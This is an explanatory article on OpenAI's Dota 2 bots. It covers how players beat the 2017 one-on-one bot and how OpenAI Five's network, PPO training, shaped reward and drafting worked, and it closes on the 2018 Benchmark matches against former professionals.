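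The bot already used the trick's basic mechanic, drawing the attention of enemy creeps. Dot Esports lists this among the skilled manoeuvres it used against the professionals, and OpenAI had praised it for influencing the other player's units. But the bot used this skill within an ordinary fight in the lane. To discover the full trick in training, a copy would have had to leave the lane, walk past two enemy towers and run around for several minutes, giving up the last hits that earned it a reward. The benefit came only at the end, so a copy that did half of the trick would have done worse than one that didn't try it. Probably no copy ever found the trick by trial and error, and without an opponent who used it, the bot had no reason to learn a defence.

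### Buying speed

For the second method, the player began with two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace. The orb slows whoever the player hits, and the wind lace makes the player walk faster. Together they made the player much faster than the bot while both heroes were at level one, so the player chased down the bot and killed it.

Winning took two kills, so the player had to use the lead from the first to get a second before the bot recovered.

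This weakness resembles the one Pajkatt found. Apparently no build on the bot's list started with these two items. When the bot judged whether it could safely step forward or still retreat, it relied on experience with opponents who could not catch it so easily. It is a little surprising that the randomisation in its training did not help more, because the team had varied the units' speed since the first experiments in March. Perhaps the range was too narrow, or perhaps varying the speed did not prepare the bot for an enemy whose every hit slowed it down. OpenAI did not report a test that would settle this.

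### Hitting with razes at level one

The third method, and the hardest to carry out, was to kill the bot at level one with Shadow Fiend's razes, three spells that strike the ground directly in front of the hero at short, medium and long range. The player cannot steer them, so to hit with one, the hero has to face the target and stand at the right distance. Several visitors rated 6k to 7k won this way by landing three to five razes in quick succession.

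This method involved no strange items or detours, unlike the other two, so it is less obvious why self-play had not prepared the bot for it. The copies it trained against also used razes well, but they may rarely have used them this way so early. A hero can learn only one ability at level one, and OpenAI's later five-player system followed fixed lists for choosing abilities and items. If the 1v1 bot also followed a list, and that list did not begin with razes, the bot would not have practised against them at level one. A simpler explanation is that the visitors were good players who sometimes landed every raze. OpenAI said that the method took a lot of skill, and over many games a few of the visitors were bound to have a very good opening.

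Two of the three methods decided the game, or nearly did, at level one. Dendi had been right about the early levels.

OpenAI wrote that fixing these problems in the one-on-one game would be similar to fixing the one Pajkatt had found. This is easy to believe for the items, since the team could have added another build to the list. The creep trick would probably have taken more work, because there was no list to add it to and someone would have had to get the training opponents to do it first, by programming or rewarding it. Sidor said the team had expected visitors to find such gaps, and OpenAI (2019) later wrote that it had known clever strategies could exploit the 1v1 bot. OpenAI did not think of such strategies as exploits in the full game, which was its next project. Surprising the other team is an ordinary part of five-against-five play, and a program would have to cope with situations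 it had never seen.

### Professionals who kept playing

After The International, OpenAI let professionals play the bot for longer, and some streamed their games. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that dozens of professionals had used it for training in the months after the tournament. Brockman said in November 2017 that the players had gone from being completely unable to beat the bot to being "pretty good" against it.

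The best result Brockman and Sidor mentioned came from a professional, whom they did not name, who had played hundreds of games. Brockman put his win rate at about 20%, and Sidor thought it might be 30%. Asked whether the player won by exploiting the bot, Sidor said no, and that the player had become essentially as good as the bot at its own style of play.

A player who wins 30% of games is not as good as his opponent, so Sidor may have been describing the later games, with the early losses lowering his average. Brockman planned to analyse the figures but gave no breakdown by date in the interview. It is also unclear whether the bot stayed the same over those hundreds of games. Even so, the result shows that a person could learn to beat the bot some of the time in the kind of game it had trained on most. At the open event, people had won mostly by getting it into situations its training had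 not covered.

### What players took from the bot

During the week of The International, the team had its semi-professional tester play Arteezy to see how he compared. Arteezy was ahead throughout, and Brockman recalled that he beat the tester to every last hit by about half a second. As a last resort, the tester successfully used a tactic the bot often used against him. In Brockman's rough description, it involved using several waves of creeps to get the opponent away from the tower, keeping some healing in reserve, and then going in for the kill.

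Brockman took this as an example of a program finding a strategy that was not obvious and teaching it to a human. Arteezy said the strategy was uncommon, but that another professional, Paparazi, had once used it against him. The bot had therefore found for itself something that at least one top player already knew. The tester still learned it from the bot and used it successfully against one of the best players in the world.

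Professionals disagreed at first about whether the bot was useful to them. Some of Monday's players thought it was wonderful, and one said he would never use it, but Brockman heard that they spent four hours that night talking about it. Sidor remembered a player who eventually beat the bot and dismissed it as useless, then calmed down five or ten minutes later and decided it would improve his practice a lot.

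When Brockman later asked Arteezy whether the bot had changed how he played, Arteezy said it had mostly helped him focus. He had practised last-hitting against it so much that this had become routine, which left him more attention for everything else.

Blitz thought the effect went further. After losing on Monday, he had predicted that the bot would "change how people play 1v1," according to Synced. By June 2018 he believed it had, and said everyone had adapted to keep up with its fast pace. His account is plausible, since he knew the professional scene well and many players had trained with the bot. But he was confirming his own prediction in a post by OpenAI, which made the bot and offered no comparison of one-on-one games before and after. Such a comparison would have been difficult because tournaments seldom included the format.

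## How did OpenAI Five learn to play as a team?

Like the 1v1 bot, OpenAI Five took in numbers from Valve's interface and learned through self-play, using PPO and a shaped reward. The full game was harder to learn because some decisions brought rewards only many minutes later and five heroes had to act together. OpenAI dealt with the delayed rewards mostly by using more computers and giving more weight to distant rewards. To encourage teamwork, it gave each hero a share of its teammates' rewards.

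The version that beat amateurs in June 2018 was much smaller than the one that beat the world champions in April 2019:

| | 6 June 2018 | August 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the LSTM, the main part of the network | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Adjustable numbers (parameters) | about 15 million | about 44 million | about 159 million |

The June count is an estimate based on the 58 megabytes OpenAI gave as the size of the parameters, assuming the usual four bytes for each one. According to Berner and colleagues, the LSTM reached its final size on 26 August 2018, three days after OpenAI Five's last match at that year's International.

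### From the game state to an action

At each step, OpenAI Five received about 20,000 numbers describing the game. A network diagram from 6 June (OpenAI, 2018) shows that these included each unit's type, position and facing direction, its health over the last 12 frames, and each hero's abilities and items. They also described the terrain around each allied hero on an eight-by-eight grid, whether it was night, and the time until the next wave of creeps.

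The number of units in view changed during a game, but the main network needed an input of fixed length. A small network first turned each unit's numbers into a list of fixed length. For each group of units, such as enemy heroes, the system then kept only the largest value in each position across those lists, so three creeps and ten creeps both produced one list of the same length.

The combined result went into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of network that carries an internal state from each step to the next. This memory matters in a game with fog of war because when an enemy walks out of sight, the state can still hold some trace of where that enemy was heading.

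The network could also make up for some gaps in its inputs. One hero can make projectiles rain down on an area, and for a while OpenAI left these areas out of the observations. OpenAI Five still learned to walk out of them because its health was dropping, but it did not learn to avoid entering them.

The LSTM's state then determined eight outputs:

- the action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell
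- the unit to target
- two coordinates for aiming at a spot
- two coordinates for moving
- the destination of a teleport
- a delay of a few frames before acting

The network gave a separate set of probabilities for each output, and the system ignored the outputs that did not apply to the chosen action. An attack, for example, needed a target but no movement coordinates. OpenAI counted 170,000 possible actions per hero, most of them invalid at any given moment.

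### Five networks that did not talk to each other

In June, OpenAI described a separate LSTM for each hero. Chauhan (2018), in a set of slides titled *OpenAI Five Dota 2 RL Agent Teardown*, asked whether the five LSTMs shared any weights. Berner and colleagues report that the heroes in the later system used five identical copies of one network. Each copy had its own memory and an extra input identifying its hero, so the five could choose different actions in the same situation.

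The June networks could not send each other messages. This surprised Irpan (2018), who had expected that each agent would at least need to know what the others had just done. But a Dota team shares its vision, so all five networks received nearly the same information about the game. They had also trained together, so if one hero usually attacked when an enemy came too close to a tower, the others could learn to expect the attack from the positions alone.

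By August, OpenAI had added a limited connection between the heroes' networks. Its diagram of 6 August (OpenAI, 2018) shows the networks pooling 512 of their 2,048 values by taking the largest of each across the team. Berner and colleagues explain that this let each copy of the network use the few inputs that differed between heroes, including each hero's previous action. In principle, a network could now get some of what Irpan had expected it to need. OpenAI's researchers did not test whether this helped, and thought the differing inputs might be unnecessary.

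### The training system

Rapid, the training software from the 1v1 project, ran a continuous cycle:

1. Programs on 128,000 processor cores played games and recorded what the agents observed, what they did and what rewards they earned.
2. They sent this experience to 256 graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU worked out how to adjust the network based on its part of the data.
3. The system averaged these adjustments and applied them to the network.
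4. The programs playing the games fetched the new version.

According to Chauhan's slides, each update used about a million observations, and the system made about 60 updates a minute. Chauhan also quotes a Google employee's guess that renting such a system would cost about $2,500 an hour.

OpenAI Five played about 180 years of Dota a day, equivalent to about 66,000 simultaneous games at normal speed, or about 2 million 45-minute games. The 1v1 bot had played more per day on half as many cores, presumably because its game had fewer heroes and ended sooner. OpenAI said its five-player system had played about 10,000 years in total by The International in August 2018.

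The network started with random parameters, so in the first games the heroes wandered around the map. After several hours they were going to lanes, collecting gold from creeps and fighting over the middle. After several days they tried to steal the other team's bounty runes (pickups that give gold) and moved between lanes to gain an advantage. Later, all five heroes learned to attack together.

### What PPO does, and what the clipping prevents

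PPO raises an action's probability if the action turned out better than expected and lowers it if it turned out worse. The expectation came from another output of the network, called the value, which predicted how much reward was still to come. Suppose the value is 2.0, and a hero then steps forward and earns a reward of 0.1, and the value in the new situation is 2.3. Ignoring the discount on future rewards, the step went 0.4 better than predicted (0.1 + 2.3 − 2.0). To estimate the action's *advantage*, PPO adds this figure to those for the following steps, giving each later step less weight.

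Good value predictions also let the training system reward a move long before it produces a result. If a hero moves into position for an attack that will destroy a tower two minutes later, the predicted value may rise at once, so the system can reward the move without waiting for the tower to fall.

It is hard to judge how far to change the policy after each batch of games, because games played with the old policy give little information about how a very different one would do. Suppose the old policy retreated 10% of the time in some situation and retreating went well. An algorithm that kept reusing the same games might raise this to 90%, even though the batch included no games in which a hero nearly always retreated.

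Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising the following quantity, averaged over the actions in the batch:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here A is the advantage, and r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

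If retreating had an advantage of +1, raising its probability from 10% to 12% would raise the score from 1 to 1.2, but raising it further would add nothing. If the advantage were −1, lowering the probability to 8% would improve the score, but lowering it further would not. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to change the policy drastically based on one batch.

Taking the smaller of the two terms matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose retreating had an advantage of −1 but its probability had risen from 10% to 20%. Then r is 2, the first term is −2 and the clipped term is −1.2. The formula uses −2, so training still pushes the probability of retreating back down.

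Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, it was −0.39, worse than random, though a very bad result on one task pulled it below zero. These tasks were tiny compared with Dota, and Berner and colleagues report no Dota run without clipping.

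Even with clipping, the new policy can end up too far from the old one, according to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Proximal Policy Optimization*. The Dota team also had trouble with old data. Early in the project, the machines finished whole games before sending in the data. By then the data could be several hours old and the network had changed thousands of times, so the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. The later system sent data after about 34 seconds of play.

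### How far ahead the agent looked

Each step of delay multiplied a reward's weight by γ, the discount factor. γ can be described by its half-life, the delay after which a reward counts half as much. The half-life in steps is the n for which γⁿ = ½, so n = ln(½) / ln(γ). Each step lasted four frames, or 0.133 seconds.

| γ | Half-life in steps | Half-life in game time | Weight of a reward ten minutes away |
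|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 346 | 46 seconds | about 1/8,000 |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 | about 5 minutes | about 1/4 |

OpenAI raised γ from the first value to the second during the training of the June version. At the start, a tower that would fall ten minutes later had almost no influence on a hero's decisions, but by the end it counted for about a quarter of its full value. It makes sense to start with a short half-life because a beginner's games give little reliable information about a decision's effects ten minutes later.

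A five-minute half-life was long for the time. OpenAI noted that the longest in the original PPO paper was half a second. But five minutes was still short compared with a full game, and the writer gwern, commenting on the June announcement, called the time horizons "absurdly short". At γ = 0.9997, a win 20,000 steps away counts for about 1/400 of its value, so the final result alone would hardly have influenced play in the opening minutes.

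OpenAI argued that the agent was planning for the long term. It was poor at last hits but good at choosing objectives, and its heroes gave up gold to group together and attack towers. This is suggestive, but the agent also got a direct reward for destroying towers. It may have grouped its heroes to take a tower within a minute or two, without planning much beyond that.

(Berner and colleagues use a different measure, which they call the horizon: the length of a step divided by 1 − γ. It is about 1.44 times the half-life. The later system's horizon eventually reached 840 seconds, a half-life of nearly ten minutes.)

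### The shaped reward

The smaller rewards made up for some of this short-sightedness by paying the agent along the way. Berner and colleagues list the amounts for the later system, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
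| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | One hero |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | One hero |
| Getting a last hit | −0.16 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |

Last hits and kills bring gold and experience, which the agent got rewards for separately. The team thought the total reward was too high, so it used penalties for both events to reduce it. A last hit was still worth about 0.4 overall. The penalties look like mistakes on their own, and Chauhan put a question mark next to the one for kills. The June amounts may have been slightly different, since Chauhan's summary of them lists last hits as a positive reward.

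The reward also depended on a hero's health, with the last part weighted most heavily. By the team's formula, falling from 25% health to zero reduced the reward nearly four times as much as falling from 100% to 75%.

The team also reduced most rewards as a game went on. Heroes grow so powerful that late in a game they can kill many creeps with one blow, and the late game would otherwise have dominated the training. The later system multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3, while a win was still worth 5.

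The other adjustment subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Otherwise, two copies of the agent might have learned to leave each other alone while both got rich. With the subtraction, if every hero on both teams earned 10, they all ended up with zero. A team also gained from its opponents' losses. A hero who died lost 1, which lowered that team's average by 0.2 and so raised each opponent's reward by 0.2.

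Mistakes in the reward were easy to miss. The code that beat amateur teams in June contained a bug that gave a hero a large penalty for reaching level 25.

### Team spirit

Most of the rewards for individual heroes encouraged them to look after themselves. OpenAI controlled this with a number between 0 and 1 that it called team spirit, written τ. If a hero earned ρᵢ by itself, it received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τ × (the team's average)

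Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. When team spirit (τ) is 0, each hero keeps what it earned. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the others receive 0.06 each. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The total is always 1, so team spirit changes only each hero's share.

It can still change what a hero should do. Suppose a hero can either take a reward of 1 or help a teammate earn 2. At τ = 0.3, taking the reward is worth 0.76 to the hero and helping 0.12. At τ = 1, taking it is worth 0.2 and helping 0.4. Helping becomes the better choice once τ passes about 0.83.

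Since a team wins or loses together, τ = 1 matches the goal best, but it makes learning harder at first. If one hero gets a last hit while another walks into a wall, both receive the same reward, and the second hero's network gets no sign that walking into walls is useless. These coincidences average out over enough games, but early in training a network learns faster from its own hero's rewards. OpenAI therefore started with a low τ and raised it during training. OpenAI described the June range as 0 to 1, Chauhan gives 0.2 to 0.97, and Berner and colleagues give 0.3 to 1 for the later run.

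Team spirit (τ) was the only part of the June system that directly encouraged teamwork. It did not specify how to cooperate, so the heroes had to learn tactics such as attacking together through practice. The rewards for towers and barracks probably also helped, because every hero received them in full whatever the value of τ.

### Practice against old versions

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. The games against past versions were meant to prevent what OpenAI called strategy collapse, in which an agent gets good at beating its latest copy but forgets how to beat anything else.

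Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. An agent that always plays rock will learn to switch to paper, and then to scissors to beat its own paper. If all its opponents play scissors, it should go back to rock, and it may repeat this cycle without getting better overall. Keeping some old opponents that play rock and paper means that an agent that always makes the same choice will lose some games.

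The later system gave each past version i of the agent a score qᵢ and selected it as an opponent with probability proportional to e^qᵢ. When the current agent beat version i, that version's score fell by 0.01/(N × pᵢ), where N was the number of past versions and pᵢ was the probability of selecting version i. When the past version won, its score did not change. Selection therefore shifted toward the versions that the agent still had trouble beating. Dividing by pᵢ compensated for rarely selected versions having fewer chances to lose.

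### Varying the games

OpenAI also carried over the 1v1 bot's randomisation and added variations for the full game.

The agents developed a habit of moving as a group of five in a single lane and fighting anyone who came near. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. A single hero that left the group would probably have done worse, so the agents had little chance of finding a better arrangement through small changes. OpenAI assigned each hero at random to one or more lanes at the start of a training game and, until a randomly chosen time, penalised it for leaving them. In the later system, the penalty was 0.15 a second, so seven seconds in the wrong lane brought a larger penalty than dying. A later test found that the lane assignments had helped little.

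The agents had a similar problem with Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Early versions died whenever they attacked it, and by the time the agents were strong enough to win, they had learned to stay away. After adding Roshan to the game, OpenAI randomized its health in training, from almost none to the normal amount. In some games even weak heroes could kill it, so the agents could learn that this was worth doing.

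The later system also drew both teams' heroes at random from those it could play, and varied the items they bought. In June, OpenAI had picked at random from a set of fixed builds. Later it removed random items from the builds and inserted others, based on how often people bought them for that hero. Berner and colleagues say this was the only part of their system that used data from human games. Varying the items was a sensible precaution, because players had beaten the 1v1 bot in 2017 with items it had never faced.

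### What stayed scripted

Even the version that beat the world champions did not make all its own decisions. Hand-written rules controlled these parts of the game:

- which items to buy, and in what order
- the order in which a hero improved its abilities
- the courier
- which items a hero kept ready to use and which it stored in its backpack

The network learned without recordings of human play, and OpenAI said in June that it had used no human data. But the system's builds and courier rules came from the scripted bot of 2017, so it contained some human knowledge of Dota.

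Berner and colleagues believe the agent could have become better if it had made these decisions too. They kept the scripts because the agent was already beating the best players, and because handing over a decision was risky. The agent might try a new action, do badly with it and quickly learn never to use it again.

Until December 2018, a script decided when OpenAI Five's heroes used buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return immediately. When OpenAI first gave the decision to the network, the network used buyback worse than the script had. The heroes then began adapting their whole strategy to games in which both sides wasted their buybacks, and their overall skill fell. OpenAI solved this by gradually increasing the share of training games in which the network controlled buyback, from none to all. If the agent's TrueSkill rating dropped, they went back and tried again more slowly.

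### Surgery

OpenAI had usually trained each major version from scratch. This became impractical because the game changed every few weeks and the network took months to train. The team instead regularly used surgery, which carries a network's trained parameters over to a new version and which it had first tried under pressure in Seattle in 2017. After a public match against former professionals in August 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported that the network had kept its parameters through six major revisions since 9 June. Berner and colleagues date the start of the final training run to 30 June and count more than twenty surgeries by the following April.

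The simplest kind added new inputs. In October 2018, for example, the team added the time until neutral creatures and runes would next appear. Each unit in the first layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has inputs 4 and 1 with weights 0.5 and 2, which gives 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 4. If a timer that reads 30 were added as a third input with a random weight, such as 0.7, the total would jump to 25 and disrupt what the rest of the network had learned. With a weight of zero, the total would still be 4.

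The new network therefore plays exactly as well as the old one and is still bad at anything that depends on the timer. But training can increase or decrease the new weight from zero if the timer turns out to be useful, because the size of an update depends on the input and on how changing the weight would affect the result.

Doubling the size of the LSTM was harder. The units in an LSTM feed into each other at every step, so new units would either disturb the old ones or have to start out identical, in which case they would all learn the same thing. The team gave the new units small random weights, choosing the largest weights that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill.

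For each operation, the team also had to convert all the past versions that served as opponents, and it ran the new network for several hours without letting it learn while the training system stabilized. The team could not easily remove inputs, so the network kept some obsolete ones that always had the same value.

OpenAI also used surgery to separate two decisions. When it first taught the agent to place wards, the network used the same output to choose where to put a ward and where to walk. OpenAI Five often dropped wards in the direction it seemed to be going, and the team suspected that training had mostly tuned the shared output for walking. They split the output into two copies that started with the same parameters and could then change separately.

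The agent had other strange habits with wards, such as putting four in the same place. In a Reddit discussion, Susan Zhang, a member of the team, suggested that the heroes were getting rid of wards to make room for other items. If so, splitting the output would not have stopped this, because the cause was the limited space in a hero's inventory, which scripts were filling.

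## How did OpenAI Five do against amateurs and former professionals?

The version of 23 April 2018 was the first to beat OpenAI's scripted bot. By the end of June, OpenAI Five had also played five teams of people, and OpenAI reported these results:

| Team | MMR | Percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's best staff players | 2.5k | 46th | Won one game and lost one in mid-May, then lost every game to the version of 6 June |
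| The best players in the audience at a staff match | 4k–6k | 90th–99th | Lost every game |
| Valve staff | 2.5k–4k | 46th–90th | Lost every game |
| An amateur team | 4.2k | 93rd | Lost two of the first three games |
| A semi-professional team | 5.5k | 99th | Lost two of the first three games |

The staff team was slightly weaker than the typical Dota player, and on 15 May OpenAI Five was about as good as the team. Three weeks later it was much better. Berner and colleagues list two games against an internal team on 6 June, and the humans conceded one of them after 15 minutes. Two games against an audience team the same day lasted about 32 and 24 minutes. The audience team included Blitz, the former professional who had lost three games to the 1v1 bot in 2017.

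The last two teams trained together, and OpenAI expected to lose heavily to both. OpenAI Five did much better than that, but two wins in three games don't show that it was the stronger side, because two equally good teams each have a 50% chance of winning at least two games out of three. OpenAI gave scores only for the "first three games", which suggests that they played more.

Practice as a team seems to have helped. Some of the audience players had higher ratings than the semi-professionals, but they had never played together and did not win a game. With so few games, this could also be chance.

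In June, both sides had to use the same five heroes: Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. This made the game much narrower than ordinary Dota, but it also meant neither side could win through a better draft.

### How it played

OpenAI Five was best at moving and fighting as a group. Blitz found its teamwork overwhelming and said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy."

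OpenAI Five also used a tactic that Blitz had learned only after eight years of playing, when Team Liquid, a professional team, told him about it. Each team has a safe lane, the side lane where its heroes can stay closest to their own tower. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its safe lane to take control of the opponent's, which moved the fighting to a place the opponent found harder to defend. Professional teams had adopted this tactic only in the previous few years. OpenAI Five had no recordings of professionals to copy, so it must have found the tactic through self-play. This is better evidence of strategic skill than its wins over weaker teams, which it might have won through fast reactions alone.

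OpenAI Five also kept the opening phase short. Its heroes ambushed opponents who strayed too far forward, then grouped up and took towers before the other team could organise a defence.

Human teams usually give most of their gold and experience to a few heroes, called cores, and leave little for the others, called supports. OpenAI Five gave its supports a lot of both early on. OpenAI argued that this made the team's damage peak sooner, so it could win fights and finish the game quickly. That may be right for a team that plans to win early, but giving supports so much was probably not a better way to play Dota in general. Berner and colleagues report that later versions began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as people do.

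Blitz rated OpenAI Five's last-hitting at about the level of the median player, whereas the 1v1 bot had taken nearly every last hit from Dendi. OpenAI Five's habit of grouping up probably explains part of the difference.

According to Berner and colleagues, early versions of OpenAI Five favored big fights, which was risky. If the bots got ahead, they could win in under 20 minutes. But if the other team avoided fighting at first, the bots fell far behind and could not recover, and these games often lasted more than 45 minutes before the bots lost.

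### Choosing heroes

OpenAI's next test was a public match in San Francisco on 5 August, called the Benchmark. In July, OpenAI announced that it had lifted several restrictions, including the one that gave both sides the same heroes. The teams could now choose from 18. By OpenAI's revised estimate, the version that played in August had used 35 petaflop/s-days of computation, about three times as much as the June version. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day.)

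OpenAI Five now needed a way to draft, and the team used a network output that estimated OpenAI Five's probability of winning. They had added it in late June to see how the network evaluated a game. They trained other outputs for the same reason, including one that predicted where a hero would be six seconds later. The network did not need any of these outputs to play.

Berner and colleagues explain that they trained the network to predict the probability of winning, with 1 as the correct answer for a win and 0 for a loss. But the training system worked on segments of about 30 seconds, and only the last segment of a game contained the result. For every other segment, the system used the network's own prediction at the end of the segment as the answer. If the network predicted 60% during a segment and 70% at the end of it, training moved the earlier prediction towards 70%. Over many games,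 the results gradually influenced predictions for earlier and earlier segments, back to the opening.

Games differ at the start mainly in which heroes are on each team, so the network's prediction at that point is an estimate of how good the line-ups are. OpenAI created an opening frame for every possible pairing of line-ups and recorded the network's prediction for each. There are 8,568 ways to choose five heroes from 18, and 1,287 ways to choose the other team from the remaining 13, which gives about 11 million pairings.

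A search program then used these predictions to draft. At each turn it picked the hero that gave the highest chance of winning against the opponents' best replies. Suppose OpenAI Five has one hero left to pick and the humans pick last. If it takes Sniper, its chance of winning will be between 60% and 65%, depending on the humans' reply. If it takes Lion, the range is 50% to 80%. The program takes Sniper, because its worst case is 60% and Lion's is 50%. It can apply the same reasoning backwards from the last pick to the first. The method took a week to implement.

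With this kind of search, the forecast stays the same if the humans make the picks the program rates best for them, and rises if they make any other. A later version, with 17 heroes, started drafts on one side of the map with a forecast of 53% or 54%. If the August version also started near even, its forecast could become very high only if the humans made picks it rated as bad.

These judgements came from games in which OpenAI Five played both sides. A forecast of 95% meant roughly that one copy would beat another 95% of the time with those line-ups. People might use the same heroes better or worse. For example, the later version rated Earthshaker low because it had trouble with Fissure, a spell that creates a wall across the ground. A person good with Fissure would get more out of Earthshaker than the forecast reflected.

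### The first two games

Kotaku Australia's *Dota 2 Pros Play Bots, Get Wrecked* reports that the human team at the Benchmark had three former professionals, one current professional and a commentator. The former professionals were Blitz, Merlini (Ben Wu) and Fogged (Ioannis Loucas). The current professional, MoonMeander (David Tan), had won two Majors, which are top tournaments. The commentator was Capitalist, or Cap (Austin Walsh). OpenAI placed the five players in the 99.95th percentile, but they were not a regular team.

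The human players were unsure of their chances before the match. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, Merlini put them at "not zero" and Fogged at 20%. MoonMeander thought that no one could beat the bots on mechanical skill and that the team would have to use the fog, items and abilities in unexpected ways. He worried most about the opening, because OpenAI Five might deny creeps as perfectly as the 1v1 bot had. Filip Wolski, who worked on the project at OpenAI, said the match could go either way.

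OpenAI Five first played a team of audience volunteers. According to GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match*, the bots destroyed the barracks in two of the three lanes in about 13 minutes, and the volunteers then gave up.

More than 100,000 people then watched the main match online. Human observers thought the line-ups in the first game were about even, but OpenAI Five calculated a 95% chance of winning. VentureBeat reports that the bots posted their forecasts in the game's public chat, where their opponents could read them.

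OpenAI Five got ahead in the lanes and soon began taking towers with all five heroes. After ten minutes it led by 13 kills to 4. When Fogged started a fight, the bots killed his whole team. The humans failed to defend their base and conceded after 21 minutes and 37 seconds. They had not destroyed any towers, according to a report by The Verge quoted in BGR's *Bots Just Beat Human Pros At 'Dota 2'* (2018). Cap tweeted that he had "never felt more useless" in his life.

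OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning the second game was 76.2%, and PC Gamer reports that it rose to 92% after a strong start. The humans did better this time. They destroyed one tower and, according to GosuGamers, had the odds in their favour at several points. They also began to find weaknesses in the bots. When a well-timed Fissure blocked one bot's path, the bot stood still and waited to die instead of looking for another way out. Humans who turned invisible could often escape easily.

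The bots still had more than twice as many kills after 20 minutes, and the humans conceded after 24 minutes and 53 seconds. GosuGamers called this game much closer than the first, but OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) later described all three Benchmark games as "very one-sided."

Afterwards, the players talked mostly about how decisively the bots fought. Fogged said human teams often stop to wonder whether they are stronger than the enemy, while OpenAI Five seemed to know and attacked immediately. A bot had chased Merlini under his own tower as the first creeps met, which he said rarely happened so early in normal play.

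MoonMeander remembered being about to kill the bots' Lion when a courier delivered a healing item, which Lion used immediately. He did not believe a person could have done that. But hand-written rules controlled the courier, which nobody could kill under the match rules, so OpenAI Five had learned only to use the item. Fogged killed Lion soon afterwards anyway.

Blitz thought the bots' mechanical advantage had mattered little. The only sign of it he noticed was how quickly their Lion used hex, a spell that briefly makes an enemy helpless, and he considered even that almost irrelevant to the game. In his view, the bots had outdrafted and outmanoeuvred his team.

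### The audience's draft

OpenAI Five had already won the best-of-three match when the teams played a third game. This time the audience and online viewers chose the bots' heroes, and they deliberately chose badly. GosuGamers describes the lineup as a "greedy, all-core draft", meaning that all the heroes need a lot of gold and experience before they become strong. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. The estimate reached 17% at one point, but the humans won after 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

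The same network had beaten the same people twice that day, but its advantage was too small to make up for a very bad line-up. The line-up seems to have been especially bad for OpenAI Five because it ruled out the usual plan of grouping up early and taking towers. The heroes were too weak at the start, and five cores had to share the gold that a human team would mostly give to two or three.

OpenAI Five also played the rest of the game poorly. Its Slark, a hero that is weak early on and should hide when outnumbered, kept leaving the safety of the trees and dying. gwern noted that many viewers thought the bots had trouble following a coherent strategy in the middle and late game. He suspected that OpenAI Five had learned to concentrate on the early game because its training made very long-range planning hard to learn. If so, opponents might survive the first attacks and win later. One of gwern's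 readers asked whether the early focus might be the best way to play. He agreed that it might, but the third game made that less likely. That game also fits the long defeats that Berner and colleagues describe.

The tricks that beat the 1v1 bot worked because it had never practised against them. The audience's trick was different, because OpenAI Five trained with random line-ups and so would have played many games with unbalanced teams. Its low forecast suggests it had learned how badly such games usually go, but it may have had little practice at surviving them. In training, the stronger team was also OpenAI Five and was good at finishing a game quickly, so the weaker team probably saw few long games in which a comeback was possible.

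A human team would probably have struggled with the heroes the audience chose too. Nobody at the Benchmark had the humans play those heroes against OpenAI Five, which could have shown whether it depended on its line-up more than people did.

The importance of the line-up also makes the first two wins less impressive. If the 95% forecast was right, OpenAI Five would nearly always have won the first game even against a copy of itself, so the humans could have played as well as the bots after the draft and still lost. The second game is slightly better evidence that OpenAI Five outplayed them, because its line-up gave it a smaller advantage. The June games are better evidence still, since both sides had the same heroes, but most of those opponents were much weaker.

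### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI Five predicted the winner correctly before all three games:

| Game | Who chose OpenAI Five's heroes | Its forecast of winning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its drafting program | 95% | Won |
| 2 | Its drafting program | 76.2% | Won |
| 3 | The audience | 2.9% | Lost |

If OpenAI Five's forecasts were accurate, it would win about 95 of every 100 games in which it forecast a 95% chance of winning. Three games with three different forecasts are too few to test that. If all three forecasts were exactly right, this set of results had about a 70% chance of happening (0.95 × 0.762 × 0.971). Forecasts of 60% for the same winners would have given it a 22% chance. The results therefore favour OpenAI Five's forecasts by about three to one, which is weak evidence. They would favour forecasts of 99% even more, so they cannot show whether OpenAI Five was overconfident.

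The first game is especially hard to interpret. OpenAI Five's win doesn't prove that the human observers were wrong to think the line-ups were about even, because it would have won half the time with even line-ups against equally good opponents, and more often against weaker ones. Even a long series of wins would leave its exact chance of winning with such a draft uncertain. If that chance were 80%, OpenAI Five would still win 13 games in a row about 5% of the time.

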